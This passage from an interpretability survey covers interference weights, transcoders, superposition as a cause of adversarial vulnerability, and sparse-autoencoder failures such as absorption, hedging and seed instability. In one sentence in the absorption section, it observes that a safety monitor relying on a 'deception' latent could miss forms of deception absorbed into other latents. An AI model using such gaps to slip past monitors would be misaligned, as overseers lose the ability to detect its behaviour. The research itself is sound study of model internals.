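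How readable the neurons can be depends partly on the facts the network stores. A person's nationality and profession help predict which language they speak and which institutions they belong to, so the network can recall these facts largely through neurons for broader concepts. Almost nothing else about a person predicts their telephone number, so the weights have to store an arbitrary pairing. Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represented related concepts. Repeating their experiment on telephone numbers and other arbitrary pairings would test whether neurons remain readable when the facts have no shared structure.

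## Which connections between features are real?

Even if every neuron in an MLP computed a single feature, its output would still have to travel through the residual stream, where many other features use the same dimensions. The connections between features therefore overlap as well. Suppose one unit writes to the stream along a direction $d_j$ and a later unit reads from it along $e_i$. The strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$ is

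$$U_{ij} = e_i \cdot d_j$$

A virtual weight is the strength of the connection between two features. No single parameter of the network holds it, so researchers calculate it by multiplying the matrices between the two features. Unrelated features also have a virtual weight if their directions happen to overlap. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because features share dimensions, and that does not improve the network's behaviour and may harm it.

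Even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't show which connections between them are real. Two consecutive layers with 100,000 features each have ten billion virtual weights between them, and most of these weights will be nonzero because the features share only 4,096 dimensions. To read the network's algorithm off the weights, we have to work out which ones the algorithm depends on.

### Copying 100 features through 20 dimensions

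Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the 2022 toy model in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They trained it on 100 features, each active 2% of the time, with 20 dimensions to store them, and treated it as a circuit that copies each feature to its own output. Such a circuit needs only 100 connections, one per feature, each of strength 1. But the trained network's virtual weights, $U = W^\top W$, also include 9,900 connections between different features. If all the feature directions have length one, the squares of these unwanted weights add up to at least 400, compared with 100 for the wanted ones.

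The note gives two definitions of interference. The first compares the observed weights with the ideal ones:

$$U = U^{\text{ideal}} + U^{\text{interference}}$$

The second uses the loss. It sets one virtual weight to zero and measures the change:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij})$$

By the second definition, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls. This can disagree with the first definition. Suppose the network has learned a copying connection with strength 0.7 instead of 1. By the first definition, this weight contains $-0.3$ of interference, but by the second, the whole weight is real, because removing it would make the network worse.

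Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but an interference weight in one network did not predict the same weight in the other. We would expect this if the task determines which features need a connection but not which unrelated features overlap. Joshua Batson had noticed a similar pattern in 2023 when comparing the two one-layer transformers of *Towards Monosemanticity*. After the toy networks trained for longer, their real weights agreed perfectly, but their interference weights still didn't.

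Comparing two runs only works if the overlaps differ between them, which they may not do when features are strongly correlated.

In this first toy model, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference weights, so discarding small weights almost avoids the problem. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder model, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the network must reproduce a sparse table of random connections. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are real, with strengths between 0 and 1. In this model, real and interference weights overlap in size.

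Interference weights can be especially large between features that never occur together. In another version, each input contained features from only one of two sets of 100. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were strongly negative. Training does little to keep a connection small if the two features it links are never active on the same input.

Undoing the compression mathematically may not work either, because features can share weights in a nonlinear way. For example, if two features are stored in one dimension as $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the next layer has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, since $2h = 2x_1 - 2x_2$. Each feature would also need a weight of 2 on its own, so adding their separate weights would give 4 instead of 2.

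### Cheap ways to find the real weights

Testing the loss for every virtual weight is impractical in a large model, so researchers use cheaper scores. The simplest is the size of the weight. Two others also take into account how often the connection matters. Writing $x_j$ for the strength of the source and $y_i$ for that of the target,

$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = U_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}\left[x_j \cdot \mathbf{1}(y_i > 0)\right], \qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij} = U_{ij}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_j\,y_i]}{\mathbb{E}[y_i]}$$

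Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average contribution while the target is active. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active. Both are zero if the source and target are never active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cautions that TWERA scores can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the text used to compute them.

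These scores assess each weight separately. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking of all the virtual weights together. They used a rebuilt version of the harder toy model, which reproduced the original behaviour only when they kept the matrix that compresses the features fixed during training. Their ranking identified the real connections much better than size, ERA or TWERA did. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the complete network, so some of the interference in this model was harmful.

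### Transcoders

In a transformer, reading virtual weights is harder because the path from one feature to another often runs through an MLP. A feature found by an SAE typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on a later feature changes from input to input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explores using a transcoder instead of an SAE. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a wider layer with few active latents. The contribution of an earlier latent $j$ to a later latent $i$ is then $f_j\,U_{ij}$, where the strength $f_j$ depends on the input but the virtual weight $U_{ij}$ does not.

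*Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, applied a related kind of transcoder to an 18-layer language model, mostly to draw a separate graph for each prompt showing which features led to the output. A virtual weight has no effect on a prompt where its source feature is inactive, so these graphs leave out a lot of interference. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason for studying single prompts. However, each graph explains only one prompt.

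It is unclear how much transcoders improve on neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", but it describes exceptions, such as latents for the word "red" that appear to combine a few polysemantic neurons into one clear concept.

### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalisation steps, which in most transformers rescale the stream by an amount that depends on the input. Every path through this model is therefore a fixed product of matrices.

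The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and added its prediction error back separately, so the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original. They multiplied out all the connections between four kinds of unit: the 4,096 possible input tokens, the 1,024 positions in the text, the transcoder's features, and the logits, which are the model's scores for the 4,096 possible next tokens. The attention module has four heads that work separately, so each connection that involves attention has four versions, one per head.

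| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to logit, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention | 104.9 million |

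One example is ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in some paper titles. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output gives "E" the highest score. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path from the input, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" has the highest combined score because it scores fairly well on all three.

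The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to the logit for "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. If training had adjusted the virtual weights directly, nothing would have pushed this one to become large. We can interpret tokens and logits without a dictionary, so a badly extracted feature can't explain this weight.

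### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance uses the model's probabilities $p$ for the next token. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight that affects only one logit $j$ and has a source of strength $s$, it becomes

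$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its token is always very unlikely when the source is active. If $s = 1$, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 23,000 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. This is the second definition from the toy model, averaged over text. For a weight to one logit, it is

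$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. If $w$ is positive, the logarithm is negative, because raising one token's score takes probability from the others. Only the second term can make up for this, and it counts only when $j$ is the right answer. For "utions" after "IN" it never is, so the weight must be harmful. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and the researchers needed a billion tokens to estimate the averages for a random sample.

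The effectiveness of the "utions" weight is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible continuations in capitals.

Sorting weights by effectiveness isn't always necessary. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text point to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as one would hope. But the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages point to Arabic script. Sorting moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

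### The newline feature

Another feature is active mainly on line breaks inside lists of declarations in code, such as Java. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature depends on where a line break occurs in the text. The direct weight from the newline token is small.

That reading is wrong because position also contributes to the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel. The slope of one against the other is $-0.993$, and their sum never exceeds about 30% of the amount required to activate the feature.

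The feature depends on the nearby text. When earlier tokens look like code, for example "public" or ");", attention raises the feature's input by about the same amount whether the current token is a line break or another kind of whitespace. The direct weights from the other whitespace tokens are strongly negative, unlike the weight from the newline token, so those tokens need much more input from attention to activate the feature. These negative weights were among the most effective and helpful ones, so the researchers found the right explanation by following the scores. But they had to study both paths together to see that the position weights don't matter.

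### Too many helpful weights

Across the whole model, the vast majority of the most effective weights are helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Harmful weights fall in a middle range of effectiveness, mixed with helpful ones.

Many virtual weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. Turner and colleagues deleted them starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of random guessing. The model performed much worse when they kept only 1% of the virtual weights, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

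Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, and a better score might not reduce that number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would mean about 158 million helpful weights, although the model has only 2.9 million parameters. Most of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of all the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%.

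Some of these weights may help only by correcting interference. A weight that lowers the score of "utions" after "IN" reduces the loss only because another weight has raised that score, so deleting both could be better than keeping both. The joint ranking by Arora and colleagues can take advantage of this, at least in a toy model.

Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering is unlikely to produce a model simple enough to read, and that researchers should look for a better basis, meaning a different set of units whose connections they would describe. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can come before any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting every pair directly takes a million weights, but connecting them through an intermediate unit for "a new word starts here" takes 2,000. The present units are also imperfect, because several of the transcoder's features are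 polysemantic and the attention heads probably are too. The researchers suggest using their scores to recognise a better basis, in which most of the weights would be useless or harmful.

### Whether interference can be ignored

If interference weights are just noise, researchers could perhaps leave them out of their explanations. Olah and colleagues think this is quite likely to be acceptable for alignment work, but they aren't fully convinced. They say it would not be acceptable for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the network get them wrong.

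On ordinary inputs, much of the interference cancels because the overlaps have mixed signs, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and their overlaps with a given readout have an average size of about 0.012. The attacker raises each feature with a positive overlap and lowers each one with a negative overlap, all by 0.01. The readout moves by about 1.25, enough to make an absent feature look fully present. With random signs, the same changes would typically move it by less than 0.02.

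Helpfulness can't reveal this danger because it is an average over ordinary text. On ordinary text, the weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm because other paths keep the score of "utions" low, but an attacker would look for inputs where those paths don't keep it low.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks when superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how much this explained in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they found that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, in turn left the models with fewer features per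 dimension.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. They trained small linear classifiers that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. The change to the input that most favours class $b$ over class $a$ is proportional to

$$E^\top(w_b - w_a)$$

where $E$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. An attack on one network worked on another only if their class directions had similar angles. The success rate was 5% for networks trained on uncorrelated data and 98% when correlations had forced them into nearly the same arrangement. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts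 produced no successful attack.

In image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on ten classes of photographs, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Shi and colleagues note that robustness to attack remained low and roughly constant across these widths, so attacks still worked when the overlaps no longer predicted their effects well. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

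Even in toy models, the amount of superposition only partly explains vulnerability to attack. Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed antipodal pairs. This may be because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small overlaps. Adversarially trained models were also more robust than you would expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

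Adversarial training might also reduce superposition simply by making some features no longer worth representing. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the model represented the strong features and dropped all 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to fit into its 20 dimensions. The setup makes this result likely, because the attacks were about five times the size of a weak feature and could easily mask it. But it shows that superposition can fall this way even if overlap isn't what makes the model vulnerable.

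Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report results that fit the theory less well. They estimated how many features a layer uses from the activity of SAE latents. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

One hundred equally active latents give $F = 100$, and $F$ is lower if a few latents dominate. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce $F$. It reduced $F$ by up to 60% in networks that had to distinguish ten classes, but raised it to as much as twice its original value in networks with two classes. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones, and the increase was larger in wider networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks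 with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to drop some. They couldn't explain why mild adversarial training sometimes raised $F$ and stronger training lowered it.

Gorton and Lewis had also studied ResNet-18 and came to a different conclusion. They found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Both studies used measures that depend on how well an SAE works, and neither measured the overlaps between features directly. A wide network could gain features and still become harder to attack if the features were arranged so that fewer of their overlaps could add up.

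## Does a single part keep one meaning?

Researchers who count a network's features or trace the connections between them usually give each neuron or latent a single label. That label should stay the same after changes that don't affect the network, such as searching different texts for examples or training another dictionary on the same activations. If the label changes, it reflects the researchers' choices as much as the network.

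### One coordinate with three descriptions

Early evidence that a single part may not keep one meaning came from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and others ran sentences from four collections of text through BERT. Annotators looked for a pattern in the sentences with the highest values on a single coordinate of the final layer's vectors. One coordinate seemed to represent a different, incompatible thing in each of three collections. Across all four, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion.

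The sentences that activate a coordinate most strongly can share a pattern even if the coordinate doesn't represent anything. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the sentences that lie furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets of top sentences for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

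These coordinates belong to the vector that passes between layers, which in theory has no privileged basis, although people often call them neurons. The result is therefore weak evidence against recent claims about MLP neurons, but it is a good reason to test any label on texts from another source.

### One latent becomes several

In feature splitting, a latent from a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a code that writes files as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with separate latents for words that start with a capital "L" and words that start with a small "l".

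The sparsity term favors splitting because one specific latent adds a smaller penalty than a general latent plus a correction. Suppose every base64 vector is the sum of a shared direction with strength 1 and a perpendicular direction for its particular kind with strength 0.5. Rebuilding the vector from a general latent and a specific one takes a total strength of 1.5, while a single latent that points along the sum takes only $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$. If the dictionary can fit a latent for each kind, the SAE can drop the general one without losing accuracy.

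Splitting is harmless if the network makes the same finer distinctions, but an SAE can also learn distinctions that the network doesn't make. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others that used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

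### A latent that misses the word "short"

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent was active on most words that start with "S", but on "short", a latent for that specific word was active instead. The direction of the "short" latent contained a component of "starts with S". Ablating this latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it had little effect.

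To see why the sparsity term rewards this, let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length one for "starts with S" and "short". The word "short" then has the vector $s + t$, and other words with "S" contain $s$ without $t$. Two latents that match the two features are both active on "short", at a total cost of 2. Now let the first latent read along $s - t$ while still writing $s$, and let the second read along $t$ but write $s + t$. On "short", the first latent reads

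$$(s - t)\cdot(s + t) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and stays inactive. The second rebuilds the whole vector alone, at a cost of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word equally well, so the sparsity term decides between them, and it favours the one whose "starts with S" latent has a gap.

Researchers would not find the gap by inspecting the inputs that activate the latent, because all of those inputs do start with "S". A safety monitor that relied on a latent for deception might likewise miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

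Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the words a linear classifier got right. The figure covers only first letters and depends on thresholds the researchers chose by hand. They think it is probably too low, since it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates.

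### Too few latents

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together.

Suppose one feature is on for 25% of inputs, and a second, at right angles to it, is on for a fifth of those inputs and no others. The dictionary has one latent, which reads and writes along the same direction. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.05, because it always misses the second feature. If we tilt it to include about 0.24 of the second feature for each unit of the first, the error falls to 0.038. The latent that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

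This time the reconstruction term causes the problem. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in the example, because the second feature never occurs alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent active more often. A stronger penalty can prevent hedging between features that tend to occur together but don't always. If the features tend to occur separately, the latent includes a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again makes no difference.

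To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. Any old latents that had contained parts of the new features should then lose those parts. The old latents shifted along the new directions by more than chance at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to style files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along this direction represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use for such links.

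Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, address absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one and requiring each to rebuild the activations alone. A small dictionary without a latent for "short" needs its "starts with S" latent to be active on that word. However, the small dictionaries suffer from hedging. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by giving each inner dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, though some absorption and hedging remained.

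### Taking "Einstein" apart

If no dictionary size avoids both problems, there may be no right size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members can't be broken down further.

To test whether an SAE finds every feature, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, the reconstruction gets worse because the SAE now counts that information twice. If the information is new, the reconstruction improves. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and adding latents like these mostly reduced its error. Smaller SAEs therefore miss some features entirely,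 such as one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

Larger SAEs might be complete, but their latents may be compounds of simpler features. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary could have six latents and use two of them for a blue square. It could also have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one, which the sparsity term favours.

Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. The "Einstein" direction had parts for scientists, Germany, famous people and words that start with a capital "E", among others. Given only the descriptions of an original latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts resembled the latents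 of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

This is good evidence that larger dictionaries contain compounds, but it doesn't rule out "Einstein" being a feature of the network. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it used no activations or interventions. A network might also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germany because they are related. Researchers who study groups of features would expect this.

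### The same data with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed between runs and matched each latent with its closest counterpart in the other run. They counted a latent as shared if the two latents' read directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their write directions did too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only the write directions. Leask and colleagues also compared only write directions, in a smaller control experiment.

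| Model | Latents | Average share with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Leask and colleagues) | 3,072 | 94% |
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Pythia 160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows differ in more than size, but Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they increased only the number of latents. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses features that another run would find. Even across nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run.

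Defenders of SAEs can reply that the most important latents are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate. This still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words far more often. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the most active latents tended to appear in every run, but many latents that appeared in only one run were more active than typical shared ones.

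Changing how SAEs are trained can make their latents more stable. The main design, which keeps the 64 strongest latents on each token, explained 89% of the variance. SAEs with the standard ReLU and sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained 83%. JumpReLU SAEs came close to the main design's accuracy with about a third as many unstable latents. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8%. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and started a new SAE from the most reproducible ones, which made it more stable with almost no loss of accuracy.

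A latent that is stable across seeds can still be wrong. The sparsity term encourages absorption whatever the seed, so the "starts with S" latent may fail to fire on the same words in many runs.

### Directions held near random

Reproducibility separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although the latents' automated descriptions could still score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests can detect that an SAE has learned its directions.

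The first experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. It had recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so the task was possible.

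The true features of Gemma-2-2B are unknown. The researchers trained SAEs on it whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. One test, probing, measures how well a single latent detects a concept such as sentiment, with guessing scoring 0.5. Another, editing, replaces the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places the city in Japan and leaves other facts about it unchanged.

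| Directions | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed at random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

With a minimum similarity of 0.8, automated descriptions predicted a latent's activity almost as well as in a fully trained SAE, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

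A latent can still change substantially while keeping a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. At that limit, a direction of length one has a component of 0.6 at right angles to where it started. Two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 could align a latent strongly with a feature. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also free to learn. Editing was clearly worse when the directions were completely fixed. The probing results are more damaging, because even fixed random directions scored nearly as well as trained ones. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

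### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE also fails to rebuild part of every activation vector. Researchers call this remainder dark matter. Shi and colleagues report a 2025 study by Engels and others that measured it for SAEs of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained share of the variance followed

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

where $N$ is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If the trend continued, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained, but no one has measured dictionaries anywhere near that limit.

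The errors are also systematic. A linear function of the activation vector predicted the squared size of the error with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the graphs from *Circuit Tracing*, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through errors that no latent explained.

How much this counts against single features depends on what the remainder contains. If it consists of rare features, researchers need larger or better dictionaries. If part of it is dense, meaning it involves many directions on every input, the activations aren't just a sum of a few features, and even a perfect SAE would miss that part. Engels and others included a dense part in their model of the remainder, but no one has yet separated the two cases.

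### Faults of the method and faults of the idea

Most of these failures are evidence against SAEs rather than against single features. In the worked example of absorption, the two features had separate directions at right angles, but the SAE still misrepresented them. The first-letter experiments also support this, because linear classifiers detected first letters better than the latents of any SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested. The model represented "starts with S" along a direction, and the classifier found it because it had labelled examples.

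Hedging is less clear-cut because, as Shi and colleagues point out, networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves. A mixed latent would then describe the network correctly.

The instability between seeds could be a problem for single features. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Each run divided the plane differently. The 20 features in this example were real, and the SAEs failed to find them. But if a network uses a plane without favouring any directions in it, the plane contains no single features to find.

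A latent can be useful even if it isn't a true unit. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a practical way of dividing up the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing its size to suit the task. This standard is much easier for a latent to meet, but it also puts SAEs in competition with simpler tools. Shi and colleagues cite Wu and others' comparison on 500 concepts, in which five supervised methods detected concepts better than SAE latents did. The one advantage SAEs keep is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

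Studying groups of latents fixes some of the failures. Splitting is the easiest to fix, since a classifier that uses both the "L" and "l" latents detects the letter much better than one that uses either alone. Absorption is harder, because grouping latents by similar directions or joint activity would probably miss the latent for "short", which overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction and isn't active together with the main latent. The Ising method of Bhalla and colleagues also uses repulsion between latents, so it might do better, but the first-letter experiments didn't test it.

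Studying groups also helps, up to a point, with differences between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, even when no two of them match. However, this region effectively takes up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, which is far too large to interpret as one group. They also don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

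Korznikov and colleagues tested small groups by giving the probe five latents instead of one. They found only modest gaps between trained SAEs and the best random baselines, and took this as evidence against groups as well. But in the layer shown in the table, the trained SAE's lead over the random baseline with a minimum similarity of 0.8 grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Groups of trained latents may therefore contain information that tests of single latents miss. Grouping can't fix hedging when the dictionary has no latent for one of the mixed features, and it can't recover the part of the activations that the SAE didn't reconstruct.

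## Do the effects of single parts add up?

Even if a neuron or latent keeps one meaning, its effect may depend on what else is in the network. Researchers usually measure a part's importance by ablating it and seeing how much worse the model does. If these effects add up, researchers can use the single measurements to predict what happens when several parts change together. Otherwise, the prediction can be wrong even if every measurement is accurate.

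Let $\Delta(A)$ be the drop in some score when a researcher removes part A, and $\Delta(AB)$ the drop when the researcher removes both A and B. The interaction between the two parts is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(AB) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

Suppose the score is 10 when the model behaves normally and 0 when the behaviour is gone.

| How A and B work together | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
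|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both are necessary | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

When either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who tests the parts one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the behaviour.

Testing pairs can fail in the same way. If any one of three parts is enough, removing one or two of them has no effect. The general definition of interaction covers a set $T$ of any size by adding and subtracting the effects of all its subsets:

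$$I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,\Delta(R)$$

For these three parts, every pair has an interaction of 0, and only the full set has an interaction of 10.

A researcher can also start with both parts removed and put one back. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, so both now look important. But if both are necessary, restoring only one does nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same trade-off in language models, where removal misses parallel routes and restoration misses chains. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two tests to recover the parallel routes.

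### Backups in GPT-2

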